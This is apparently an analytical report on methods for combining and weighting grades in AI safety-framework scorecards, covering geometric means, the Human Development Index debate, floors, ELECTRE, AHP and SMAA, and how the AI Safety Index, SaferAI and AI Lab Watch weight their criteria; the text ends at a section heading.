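Some graders might prefer to score an A as 6 and an F as 1. This adds one point to every total if the rule is an average and changes nothing else. It has a large effect on a geometric mean, raising X's total from 0 to 3.60 and Y's from 3.26 to 4.26.

| Points for A to F | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0 | 3.26 |
| 6 to 1 | 3.60 | 4.26 |
| 100 to 50, in steps of 10 | 82.0 | 82.7 |
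| 12 to 7 | 10.29 | 10.28 |

On a scale from 100 to 50, similar to the marks at many American schools, Y's lead almost disappears. If an A is worth 12 and an F is worth 7, X ranks first again. Moving the grades farther from zero makes the differences between them proportionally smaller, so a geometric mean behaves more like an ordinary average.

A grader who multiplies scores therefore needs to know whether an F should count as zero. The rubric's definition of an F includes a framework that "completely fails" to satisfy the criterion, which suggests zero, but also that almost every part needs improvement, which suggests a score above zero. Even a small value above zero affects the result. If an F is worth 0.1 points and the other letters keep their values on the scale from 5 to 0, X gets 1.64. If an F is worth 0.5, X gets 2.59.

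Probabilities do have a natural zero, which means no chance. This is another reason to convert grades to estimated probabilities before multiplying them, although few graders would claim to know whether an F on credibility means a 1% or a 10% chance.

### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has dealt with similar problems in its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income per person. Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of the three scores. The *Human Development Report 2010* replaced this with a geometric mean, so that a high score on one component could no longer fully make up for a low score on another. UNDP wanted poor performance on any component to show up in the total.

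The formula is still in use, and its effect is usually mild. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) use Benin as an example, with scores of 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. The geometric mean of these scores is 0.515, compared with an average of 0.525.

Martin Ravallion, then director of the World Bank's development research group, objected to the trade-offs the new formula implied. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra income a country would need to keep the same score if its life expectancy fell by one year. For Zimbabwe, the poorest country, the figure was $0.51 per person per year, less than 0.3% of its average income. A policy that shortened lives by a year and added 52 cents to annual incomes would therefore have raised Zimbabwe's score. In the richest countries, the figure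 was about $9,000. It was over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, although average income was only 460 times higher.

This follows because a geometric mean makes gains most valuable on whichever component is closest to zero. In Zimbabwe that component was income, so a tiny increase in income could make up for a large loss of life expectancy. In all but eight of 169 countries, the switch lowered the value that the index placed on longevity.

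The same could happen on a safety scorecard. If a company raises its framework's transparency grade from E to D but lets credibility fall from B to C, the average stays the same. The product rises from 4 × 1 = 4 to 3 × 2 = 6, so the company gets a better total for a framework that is less likely to work. To prevent this, credibility would need an exponent about 2.4 times as large as transparency's. A geometric mean rises most when the lowest grade improves, and that grade may not be for the criterion that matters most for safety.

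In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion agreed with UNDP that perfect substitution had been a flaw in the old index, but disagreed about the remedy. A defender of the new index had argued that its trade-offs were irrelevant and that even calculating them was incorrect. Ravallion replied that UNDP had changed the formula to reduce substitution, and that the degree of substitution is itself a matter of trade-offs. Sudhir Anand, an economist who had worked on the index's methodology in the 1990s, called the criticism "compelling" in *Recasting Human Development Measures* (2018).

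Ravallion preferred an index proposed by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which raises each component to a power between 0 and 1 and then averages the results. The index rewards improvements at the bottom of a scale more than those at the top. If the power is 0.5 and each grade is expressed as a share of the maximum, X gets 0.71 and Y gets 0.81, so Y ranks first, but X's total does not fall to zero.

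However, the components still add up separately, so X gets as much credit for compliance as it would if its safeguards worked. Multiplying the components solves this problem. In *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, the economist Eduardo Zambrano finds a similar tension in scoring countries, arguing that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the Human Development Index but produce less sensible rankings. Someone designing a scoring rule should therefore check its rankings by testing it on a few invented frameworks, and check its trade-offs by calculating how much a company could give up on credibility in return for a gain elsewhere.

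UNDP has also had to decide where zero lies. It sets zero for life expectancy at 20 years because no country in the 20th century had a lower figure, and zero for schooling at no years because societies can subsist without formal education. Both choices are debatable. In a related index that adjusts for inequality, UNDP applies a geometric mean to individuals' years of schooling. Some of these are zero, so it adds one year to every observation. This is the same step as changing a scale of 0 to 5 into a scale of 1 to 6, which raised X's total from 0 to 3.60.

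UNDP uses a plain average rather than a geometric mean to combine its two measures of education, the schooling that adults have had and the schooling that children can expect, because it thinks one can reasonably substitute fully for the other. A grader must likewise decide how far credibility and robustness can substitute for each other. Several independent safeguards can partly make up for weak evidence about each of them, but not if they all depend on the same untested assumption. A plain average of the two grades is therefore probably too generous.

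### Lowest grades, floors and caps

If the total is the lowest grade, strengths cannot offset weaknesses at all. X gets an F and Y gets a C because those are their lowest grades. This rule needs no weights or conversion of letters to points, but it assumes that an F on one criterion is as bad as an F on another.

Using the lowest grade as the total also ignores most of what the graders found. If a company raised six of its seven grades from E to A, its total would still be E. Long lists of criteria make this worse, because almost every framework fails on something. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies on 65 criteria, and seven scored 0% on involving internal auditors, so at least those seven would tie at zero under this rule.

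A floor is more selective, because the grader sets a minimum only for the criteria that no strength elsewhere should offset. Frameworks that meet the minimum are scored by an average, and those that don't either fail outright or have their total capped. In the example at the start of this section, the floor is a D on credibility and on robustness, and the cap is 2 points. X's total falls from 3.57 to 2, and Y's stays at 3.29. An F on external scrutiny would lower the average but wouldn't trigger the cap. The rule is easy to explain, and it makes the grader's priorities public.

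The main drawback is that a floor magnifies the effect of grading errors near the cut-off. Z, for example, has D's on credibility and robustness and five A's, so it just meets the floor, with an average of 4.14. If a grader gave it an E on credibility instead, the average would be 4.00, but the cap would reduce the total to 2. That one-letter difference would lower Z's total by 2.14 points, 15 times the 0.14 it would lose without the cap. Two competent graders could easily disagree on whether Z deserves a D or an E.

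Z also shows that a floor doesn't stop strengths from offsetting weak grades above the minimum. Despite two D's on effectiveness, it scores 4.14 to Y's 3.29. Z would fall below a floor at C, but Alaga and colleagues expect the middle grades to be the hardest to tell apart, so that floor would probably produce more disputed cases than a floor at E.

A sliding cap makes the jump smaller. For example, the total could be capped at one point above the lower of the two effectiveness grades. X would then get 1, Y would keep its 3.29, and Z would get 3. If Z's credibility fell to an E, its total would drop to 2. A one-letter error would therefore lower the total by one point, which is still a lot but much less than 2.14. Graders could also use a larger panel for frameworks close to a floor and publish how many members put the framework below it.

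A floor on a criterion also gives a company just below it a strong reason to improve on that criterion, which is the purpose of the rule. But once the company clears the floor, it faces the same incentives as under an average.

### Outranking with a veto

ELECTRE is a group of methods that the French researcher Bernard Roy began to develop in the 1960s. It belongs to multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for comparing options judged on several criteria at once. Most of the rules above turn a framework's grades into one number. ELECTRE instead compares options in pairs and asks whether there is enough reason to say that one is at least as good as the other. In a simple version, framework A outranks framework B if it passes two tests:

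- The criteria on which A does at least as well as B have enough of the total weight, for example 60%.
- A is not far worse than B on any criterion. If it trails by a set number of grades, for example three, that criterion vetoes the claim.

X does at least as well as Y on five of the seven criteria, which have 71% of the weight, so it passes the first test. But it trails Y by four grades on credibility, which triggers the veto. Y fails the first test against X because it leads on only two criteria, with 29% of the weight. Neither outranks the other, so ELECTRE treats them as incomparable.

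Here, each criterion's full weight goes to the side that leads on it, whether by one grade or two, so the grader doesn't have to decide how much transparency would make up for a loss of credibility. This suits graders who believe credibility is more important but can't give an exchange rate between the two.

"Incomparable" may be an accurate result when one framework is well run but unlikely to work and the other is mediocre at most things, but it would frustrate many readers, who consult a scorecard to learn which company did better. Pairwise comparisons can also be circular. With three equally weighted criteria, A can beat B on two, B can beat C on two, and C can beat A on two. The thresholds, like the position of a floor, are a matter of judgment. If the veto required a gap of five grades, X would outrank Y.

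Another limitation of a veto between companies is that it depends on relative grades. If every company had an F on credibility, none would trail another, and the veto would never apply. A variant called ELECTRE TRI instead compares each option with fixed reference profiles. If the profile for an acceptable framework had a C on every criterion, X would trail it by three grades on credibility and could not qualify. Y would meet or exceed the profile on all seven criteria. This version is more useful for safety frameworks because it allows every company to be rated inadequate.

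### Standards that require every item

Legal standards often list requirements instead of adding up scores, so meeting most of them well doesn't excuse failing one. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) takes this approach to systemic risk. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that each identified systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable, so excellent protection against cyberattacks can't make up for an unacceptable risk from biological weapons.

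The requirement about overall risk matters because individually acceptable risks can add up, and a rule that only checked the items one by one would not account for this. For example, ten independent risks with a 1% chance each give a 9.6% chance that at least one occurs.

The Code also separates adequacy (whether a framework's measures are appropriate for the risks) from adherence (whether the company has followed them), which a single score would merge. Companies must assess their frameworks on both at least once a year after releasing a model. The two correspond closely to the rubric's effectiveness and adherence categories, and the Code provides no formula for trading one against the other.

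It does allow a narrower kind of substitution. A company may depart from certain listed security measures if it adopts alternatives that achieve the same objectives. It can replace one way of protecting a model from theft with another, but not with good documentation. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, presents the Code's structure as a defense against gaming. Since the detailed commitments all serve to keep risks acceptable, a company gains less by optimizing for one measure alone.

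A scorecard could copy the principle that strengths may offset weaknesses among measures that serve the same end, but not across different ends. The rest of the Code's approach would be harder to copy, because its test applies to the risks of a particular model, while the rubric grades the quality of a document. A regulator can also demand confidential evidence that most graders never see. The Code lets companies define and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, within certain limits, so a company could set a lenient threshold for biological risk and pass that test without good safeguards.

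A pass-or-fail standard also doesn't rank the frameworks that pass, and it gives a framework that misses one requirement the same result as one that misses all of them. If every current framework failed, readers would learn that the industry is inadequate but not which company is closest to adequate. A scorecard can report both by first stating which frameworks meet the minimum on every essential criterion, then comparing frameworks within the passing and failing groups. That comparison still requires a scoring rule, and most rules require weights.

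## Methods for choosing weights

A grader who thinks credibility matters more than transparency has to express that opinion as numerical weights before averaging the grades. Researchers in multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) have developed several methods for handling weights. Some use people's judgments about the criteria, others calculate weights from the grades, and a few avoid settling on a single set of weights.

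Frameworks X and Y illustrate the effect of each method. X has F's on credibility and robustness and A's on the other five criteria, while Y has two B's and five C's. Y has the higher weighted average if credibility and robustness together have more than a third of the weight.

### Swing weighting

*An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), by the UK civil service's Government Analysis Function, calls it invalid to choose weights by asking experts how important each criterion is. People might give a safety criterion a very high weight because safety is important, even if the best and worst options hardly differ on it, and the weight would then magnify a trivial difference.

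The guide recommends swing weighting, in which people judge the value of moving from the worst level of a criterion to the best. An analyst could use this method for safety frameworks.

1. Fix the two ends of each scale. On the rubric's scale these are F and A.
2. Describe an imaginary framework with an F on all seven criteria, and ask the panel which single grade they would most want to raise to an A. That swing gets 100 points.
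3. Ask which grade they would raise next, and continue until all seven swings are in order.
4. Ask how much each swing is worth compared with the one that got 100 points.
5. Divide each criterion's points by the sum of all the points.

The panel ranks the swings before rating them because people's rankings are more repeatable than their numerical ratings. The points below are invented.

| Criterion | Points for a swing from F to A | Weight |
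|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 100 | 33.3% |
| Robustness | 70 | 23.3% |
| Compliance | 50 | 16.7% |
| Feasibility | 30 | 10.0% |
| External scrutiny | 25 | 8.3% |
| Transparency | 15 | 5.0% |
| Empowerment | 10 | 3.3% |

These weights give X a total of 2.17 and Y a total of 3.57.

Comparing seven swings at once is difficult, so the panel could first compare the swings within each category. In adherence, for example, they might give compliance 100 points, feasibility 60 and empowerment 20. They would then compare only the top swing from each category. If compliance is worth half as much as credibility, the analyst halves all the adherence points, which gives the 50, 30 and 10 in the table.

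The range of grades matters most when a scorecard rescales them. Suppose current frameworks range from F to D on credibility and from F to A on transparency. The grader rescales both criteria so that the worst framework gets 0 and the best gets 100. The panel thinks a full swing from F to A is worth 100 points on credibility and 40 on transparency. If all steps between letters are equal, the swing from F to D on credibility is worth only 40 points, so the rescaled criteria should get equal weights.

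Company M has a D on credibility and an F on transparency, and company N has an E and a B. After rescaling, M scores 100 and 0, and N scores 50 and 80. Equal weights put N ahead by 65 to 50, and the panel's original weights on the unscaled grades also put N ahead. But if the grader had asked about importance and applied weights of 100 and 40 to the rescaled scores, M would lead by 71 to 59. In this case swing weighting, the correct method, gives credibility less weight, so it doesn't automatically favor the criterion people care about most.

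People often adjust their weights too little when the range changes, so it is safer to keep the scale from F to A for every criterion, even if no company gets an A.

Panel members may also refuse to say what better compliance is worth, since an expert could sensibly reply that it depends on whether the safeguards work. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts not to ignore such replies, because a weighted average is only valid if the rate of exchange between two criteria doesn't depend on the level of a third. The analyst could instead use swing weighting only within the effectiveness and adherence categories and then multiply the two category scores.

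### Weights from a ranking

Experts who can't say how many points a swing is worth may still agree on how to rank the swings. Several formulas convert a ranking into weights. The best known is the rank-order centroid, which averages all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. With two criteria, the more important one could have anywhere from 50% to 100% of the weight, so it gets 75% and the other gets 25%.

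For *n* criteria, the weight of the one in position *i* is:

(1/*i* + 1/(*i* + 1) + … + 1/*n*) ÷ *n*

If credibility is first among the rubric's seven criteria and robustness is second, their weights are:

- Credibility: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7) ÷ 7 = 0.37
- Robustness: (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7) ÷ 7 = 0.23

X's total falls to 2.0 and Y's rises to 3.6. The order of the other five criteria doesn't affect the totals because neither X's grade nor Y's varies across them. Y would win even if robustness were ranked last, since credibility alone has more than a third of the weight.

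The formula has a large effect for how little information it uses. Danielson (2023) points out in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* that it tends to favor the top criterion, and it can misrepresent someone who sees the criteria as nearly equal. Other formulas produce flatter weights from the same ranking. With seven criteria, rank-sum weights give seven points to the first, six to the second and so on. Sum-reciprocal weights add these points, divided by seven, to the reciprocals of the ranks (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on).

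| Formula | Credibility | Robustness | Last criterion | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank sum | 25.0% | 21.4% | 3.6% | 2.68 | 3.46 |
| Sum reciprocal | 30.3% | 20.6% | 4.3% | 2.45 | 3.51 |
| Rank-order centroid | 37.0% | 22.8% | 2.0% | 2.01 | 3.60 |

Y ranks first under all three, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the formula.

Researchers have often compared these formulas by simulation. They generate "true" weights, give each formula only the order of those weights, and count how often the formula's weights produce the same winner as the true ones. Danielson cites a 1996 study by Barron and Barrett in which the rank-order centroid beat equal weights, rank-sum weights and reciprocal weights. But simulations often draw the true weights evenly from all those that fit the ranking, which is the assumption behind the rank-order centroid.

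*An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compared eight formulas for turning rankings into weights with a large sample of weights that people had given. Sum reciprocal came closest on average. A formula that makes each weight 0.716 times the one above it did just as well on three of the study's four measures, and rank sum was generally next. Scorecard designers who have only a ranking of the criteria should probably use sum-reciprocal weights, or at least check that their result doesn't depend on using rank-order centroid weights.

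A ranking also can't show that credibility is far ahead while everything else is close. In the Simos procedure, people arrange cards naming the criteria from least to most important and insert blank cards to mark bigger gaps. In the original version, the analyst numbers all the cards from the bottom, including the blanks, and makes the weights proportional to the numbers. If a panel put one blank just below robustness and two between robustness and credibility, credibility would be card 10 and robustness card 7, giving them 31% and 22% of the weight. Without blanks, the weights are the same as rank-sum weights.

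### The analytic hierarchy process

Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) in the 1970s. People using it compare two criteria at a time and say how many times as important one is as the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

Suppose a grader compares the rubric's three categories and judges effectiveness twice as important as adherence and five times as important as assurance, and adherence three times as important as assurance. The reverse comparisons are the reciprocals.

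| | Effectiveness | Adherence | Assurance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.58 |
| Adherence | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 0.31 |
| Assurance | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.11 |

To find the weights, the analyst multiplies the three numbers in each row, takes the cube root, and divides each root by the sum of all three. For effectiveness, the cube root of 1 × 2 × 5 is 2.15, and 2.15 ÷ 3.70 = 0.58. Saaty's own method uses the matrix's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights when there are three categories. If each category score is the average of its criteria, X gets 2.09 and Y gets 3.58.

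The grader's three answers don't quite agree. If effectiveness is twice as important as adherence, and adherence is three times as important as assurance, effectiveness should be six times as important as assurance, but the grader said five. AHP has a test for this:

1. Find the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is exactly 3 for three perfectly consistent comparisons. Here it is 3.0037.
2. Subtract 3 and divide by 2, which gives a consistency index of 0.0018.
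3. Divide by 0.58, the average index for random matrices of this size. The result is a consistency ratio of 0.003.

Saaty's usual limit is 0.10, so these answers easily pass. If the grader had instead said that assurance was twice as important as effectiveness, the ratio would have been 0.63, and the analyst should have asked the grader to reconsider. A low ratio only means that the answers are consistent with each other, so a grader who always overrates transparency can pass too. Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella mention further criticisms, including disputes over what the eigenvector weights and the consistency ratio mean.

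AHP also repeats the mistake that swing weighting avoids, because it has people judge how many times as important one category is as another. The Government Analysis Function notes that AHP doesn't support swing weighting unless someone modifies it. The analyst could do so by asking people to compare swings from F to A.

The best-known criticism of the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) is that adding a third option can reverse the order of the first two. In its original form, AHP divides each option's score on a criterion by the sum of all the options' scores on that criterion. Suppose a grader gives credibility and transparency equal weight, converts grades A to F into points from 5 to 0, and treats the points as ratios. Framework P has an A on credibility and a D on transparency, while Q has a C and a B. Q ranks above P, but adding framework R, with an E and a B, moves P above Q.

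| Framework | Credibility | Transparency | Score without R | Score with R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 2 | 0.479 | 0.378 |
| Q | 3 | 4 | 0.521 | 0.367 |
| R | 1 | 4 | | 0.256 |

R comes last and is no better than Q on either criterion, but adding it moves P into first place. R's B for transparency raises that criterion's sum from 6 to 10, so Q's lead on transparency shrinks. The sum for credibility rises only from 8 to 9, so P keeps most of its lead on credibility.

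According to *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aires and Ferreira, 2018), Valerie Belton and Tony Gear described rank reversal in 1983, and Saaty and Luis Vargas replied the next year. One of Saaty's replies is that a change of rank is sometimes right. Saaty's *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory* argues, for example, that a new option can make a rare quality common and therefore less valuable. That may be true of luxury goods, but a safety framework doesn't become less effective because another company publishes a similar one.

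Another reply is to change the calculation. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing Criticisms of the AHP*, point to an "ideal mode", which divides each score by the best score on that criterion instead of by the sum of the scores. Q then scores 0.80 and P scores 0.75, with or without R. Adding a framework can't change the ranking unless it raises the best score on some criterion. A new framework with an A on transparency would raise that criterion's best score from 4 to 5 and leave P and Q tied at 0.70.

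A scorecard can avoid some rank reversals by using AHP only to set the weights and grading every framework on a fixed scale from A to F. Deleting a criterion could still reverse a ranking, even if all companies have the same grade on that criterion. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) discusses this kind of reversal. For example, if all companies got an F on robustness and the grader dropped it as uninformative, credibility might receive the whole weight of the effectiveness category and count twice as much as before.

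### Panels that disagree

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga and colleagues propose that experts grade frameworks through surveys or Delphi studies, but they don't propose either method for setting weights. A Delphi study would also work for setting weights if the experts rated swings instead of frameworks. Alaga and colleagues warn that participants may move toward the views of "leading" experts instead of the strongest arguments. This seems at least as likely with weights, since there is less evidence to check them against.

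The Government Analysis Function separates subject matter experts, who judge how well an option performs, from the stakeholders whose preferences determine the weights, although one person can have both roles. A biosecurity researcher is well placed to judge whether a safeguard would stop a determined attacker, but deciding how much extra transparency would compensate for a weaker safeguard is partly a value judgment. A panel that sets weights for a public scorecard should therefore probably include people other than technical experts.

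If the experts still disagree, the organizers can average their weights. When the scorecard uses a weighted average, this gives the same totals as averaging the totals each expert would calculate. But it can produce a ranking that most of the panel would reject. Suppose three of five experts give effectiveness 30% of the weight and the other two 60%. The three would rank X first, by 3.5 to 3.3. The average weight is 42%, which puts Y first by 3.42 to 2.90, because the two experts who favor Y hold more extreme views. Using the median weight of 30% would put X first but ignore how strongly the minority disagrees.

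Experts' AHP judgments need to be combined with a geometric mean rather than an arithmetic mean. If one expert thinks effectiveness is four times as important as adherence and another thinks it is a quarter as important, the arithmetic mean of 4 and 1/4 is 2.125. The arithmetic mean of the reverse comparisons is also 2.125, so each category would be about twice as important as the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions, which makes the two categories equally important.

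An average can also hide experts' different reasons for disagreeing. Some may expect even well-designed safeguards to fail if companies don't follow them, while others may doubt that outside audits work. Discussion could settle some of these factual questions. When it doesn't, the organizers can report the ranking under each group's weights.

### Weights derived from the grades

Some methods calculate weights without asking anyone. They are often called "objective", but they measure how the grades vary between companies.

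The entropy method gives more weight to criteria on which companies differ more. The analyst divides each company's score by the sum of all companies' scores on that criterion, which gives a set of shares *p*. For *m* companies, the criterion's entropy is:

*E* = −(sum of *p* × ln *p*) ÷ ln *m*

Entropy (*E*) is 1 when all companies have the same score and falls as the scores become more unequal. Each criterion's weight is proportional to 1 − *E*. The table below applies the method to the twelve companies' scores from Stelling and colleagues.

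| Dimension | Median score | Entropy weight |
|---|---|---|
| Risk treatment | 21% | 31% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 27% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 23% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 18% |

Stelling and colleagues call risk analysis and evaluation the industry's weakest area, and ten of the twelve companies scored below 22% on it. This area gets the least weight because the companies' scores differ less there than in other areas. If all twelve had received the same low score, its weight would have been zero.

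A related method called CRITIC multiplies a criterion's standard deviation by a measure of how little it correlates with the others, so it gives more weight to criteria that add new information. Principal component analysis does nearly the opposite, because it finds the weighted combination of criteria that accounts for as much of the variation between companies as possible, and criteria that rise and fall together tend to get large weights. Both are reasonable ways to summarize data, but neither shows whether credibility matters more than transparency, since such methods, as Danielson writes, "measure information content, not value."

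The weights would also change whenever a company joined the scorecard or revised its framework. A company could then lose points even though neither its own framework nor the graders' values had changed.

The benefit-of-the-doubt method gives each company the weights that make it look best compared with the others. Researchers have used it to compare countries, on the theory that governments can legitimately have different priorities and do best on what they care about. X would put all its weight on the five criteria where it has A's, Y would put all of its on credibility and robustness, and both would get a perfect score. A company shouldn't be able to decide that it doesn't matter whether its safety framework works. Setting a minimum weight for credibility would prevent this, but someone would have to choose the minimum.

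### Leaving the weights open

A scorecard can also show how the ranking depends on the weights without choosing any. The first step is to look for dominance, where one framework scores at least as well as another on every criterion and better on at least one. The dominant framework has a higher weighted average under any positive weights.

When each of two options beats the other on some criterion, analysts can use stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA). A computer draws thousands of sets of weights at random, ranks the options with each set, and counts how often each option comes first. If the graders agree on something, such as which criterion matters most, the computer uses only weights consistent with it.

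With just two frameworks, it is possible to calculate the shares directly.

| What the graders agree on | Share of weights that put Y first |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% |
| Credibility has the largest weight | 91% |
| Credibility has the largest weight and robustness the second largest | More than 99.9% |

If graders agree on nothing about the weights, X wins under 65% of the possible weightings. Once they agree that credibility should have the largest weight, Y wins under 91% of the weightings that fit this ranking, even if they haven't set exact weights or decided where robustness ranks. This is useful for a panel that can't agree on exact weights, because it shows how much agreement is enough.

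However, these shares depend on treating all sets of weights as equally likely, an assumption much like equal weighting, so they aren't probabilities that Y is the better framework. If the computer drew weights for the three categories instead of the seven criteria, Y's share with no agreement among the graders would be 44% instead of 35%. Grouping the criteria differently therefore affects SMAA too, but less as the graders agree on more.

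A related approach is to choose the option that does best in the worst case. EPFL's *A New Paradigm for Multicriteria Decision Making* (2025) describes work by Thomas Weber, a professor there, on choices with guaranteed performance across all plausible weights. A simple version divides each framework's total by the higher of the two totals. Y always gets at least 60%, even if credibility and robustness have no weight, while X gets 0% if those two criteria have all the weight. A cautious panel could therefore prefer Y without agreeing on a set of weights, but it would first have to decide which weights were plausible. If effectiveness could never have more than a quarter of the weight, for example, X would always have the higher total.

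### Existing uses in AI

As of December 2026, no published study appears to use swing weighting, rank-order centroid weights, AHP or SMAA to weight the criteria for AI safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues weight each criterion by their own assessment of its importance for managing risk. They publish the weights, but their description of the scoring process doesn't include a formal procedure for choosing them. The Future of Life Institute leaves the weights to its reviewers' discretion. Alaga and colleagues include three weights in a formula in a footnote to their rubric, but they don't suggest values for them or a way to choose them.

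The closest work concerns choices between AI systems. In a 2026 article in *Array*, Olabanjo and Honenberger call the difficulty of balancing several goals in decisions about AI the "n > 2 Criteria Problem". They tested five MCDA methods, including a weighted sum and AHP, on a medical institution's choice among ten simulated diagnostic tools that differed in accuracy, fairness, transparency and cost. They ranked the tools under four sets of weights, each for a different setting in which the institution might use them, and then varied the weights to see how the rankings changed.

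The study demonstrates how to apply the methods, but it can't show which weights suit a safety scorecard. A hospital choosing a tool can use its own priorities and bears the consequences itself, whereas a scorecard's weights affect companies and readers who had no part in choosing them, so its publisher has more to justify. In the main example from *HugSelect* (2026), a system that recommends AI models with a weighted sum, the weights also reflect one user's needs: 0.25 each for task type and license, 0.20 for file format, and 0.15 each for perceived efficiency and reliability.

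*LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025) goes further and replaces the experts with a language model. The model simulated a panel from several disciplines and made the pairwise comparisons that AHP needs to weight ten criteria for judging cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for security training. The researchers did this because consulting a large group of experts takes time and effort. A simulated panel could help a scorecard's organizers test their questions before a real panel meets. It would be a poor way to set the final weights, because companies and readers could reasonably ask whose priorities the weights reflect, and there would be no real panel members to explain them.

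## How published scorecards weight their criteria

Publishers of AI safety scorecards set their weights by judgment. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, weights six domains equally and lets expert reviewers decide what matters within each. SaferAI gave each of 65 criteria a percentage weight, and Stelling and colleagues list all the weights. *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) introduced a new version of AI Lab Watch, although Stein-Perlman saw it mostly as a collection of information.

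| | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safety practices of nine companies | Safety frameworks of twelve companies | Safety practices of seven companies |
| Graders | Seven outside experts | Four SaferAI researchers | Its author |
| Weights | Equal for six domains; reviewers decide the rest | Equal for four dimensions; fixed percentages below that | Chosen by the author for categories and criteria |

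### The AI Safety Index

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's scorecard has 37 indicators in six domains: safety frameworks, risk assessment (the tests a company has run), current harms, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The total score therefore describes a company's safety practices in general rather than its safety framework alone. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework, yet each got a D- for safety frameworks. The institute explains that these grades largely reflect Chinese regulation.

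The institute produces the grades in four steps.

1. Its staff collect evidence from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies, and sort it by indicator.
2. Reviewers read the evidence for the domains they know best and give each company one letter grade per domain. They decide for themselves how much each indicator counts.
3. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, with an A+ worth 4.3 points, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7 and so on down to 0 for an F.
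4. It averages the six domain scores and turns the result back into a letter.

Anthropic scored highest with 2.66 points, a C+. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Each domain has one sixth of the total weight, regardless of how many indicators it contains. If a reviewer counted all indicators within a domain equally, each of the four indicators on safety frameworks would make up 4.2% of the total weight, and each of the ten on information sharing would make up 1.7%. One of those ten indicators is whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

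The equal domain weights also limit the effect of adding indicators. The July edition adds two under current harms, one on major safety incidents and one on military use of AI. In a plain average of all indicators, these additions would have raised the weight of current harms from 20% to 24%. Under the institute's rule, the domain's weight stays at 16.7% and is divided among nine indicators instead of seven.

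The percentages for single indicators are only a guide, because reviewers can ignore them. A reviewer could base the whole grade for safety frameworks on whether the company's thresholds would ever trigger a safeguard. This flexibility is an advantage over a fixed average, because an expert grading the whole domain can give less credit for good governance if the safeguards are unlikely to work.

The drawback is that outsiders can't see how the experts weighted the criteria. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, and not every reviewer grades every domain. It acknowledges a tension between expert discretion and consistent grades across reviewers and domains.

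Converting the total back into a letter distorts the result further. The institute rounds down, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ although it is much closer to the 2.7 needed for a B- than to the 2.3 needed for a C+. OpenAI's total fell only from 2.31 to 2.28 between the last two editions, but its grade dropped from a C+ to a C.

### A total that hid six changes

Anthropic's total was 2.66 in the July edition and 2.67 in the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), even though all six of its domain grades changed.

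| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B | C+ | Down |
| Current harms | C+ | B- | Up |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | B- | Up |
| Existential safety | D | D+ | Up |
| Governance and accountability | B- | B | Up |
| Information sharing | A- | B+ | Down |
| **Total** | **2.67 (C+)** | **2.66 (C+)** | |

Anthropic's largest letter-grade change was in risk assessment, where it fell from a B to a C+. A B requires at least 3.0 points and a C+ means less than 2.7, so the score fell by more than 0.3. The other five domains must together have gained roughly 0.2 points or more, because the total stayed almost the same.

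In December, Anthropic had the best score in all six domains, but by July OpenAI was ahead in one of them, risk assessment. The totals alone don't show this change, which the institute attributes to OpenAI's broader set of evaluations and its varied external testing.

Anthropic's higher grade for safety frameworks is harder to interpret. It rose from a C+ to a B- even though Anthropic had removed its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026. The July edition recommends that Anthropic restore them, and reviewers complained that such retreats by several companies had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute also praised Anthropic's framework for being comparatively detailed and for committing to third-party audits, so the reviewers may have thought these strengths outweighed the lost commitments. Nobody outside the panel can tell how much the removal counted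 without the reviewers' individual grades and weights.

Some of the six changes may have little to do with Anthropic. Two of the eight reviewers from December, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, had left the panel by July, and Robert Trager had joined it. The current harms domain also covered more than before. And a very small change in score can change a letter grade if the score was already close to a boundary.

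The difference of 0.01 in the total is too small to mean anything. One reviewer changing a B to a B- in one domain could have caused it. If five reviewers grade that domain, the 0.3-point change lowers the company's domain score by 0.06 and its total by 0.01.

### Whose priorities the index reflects

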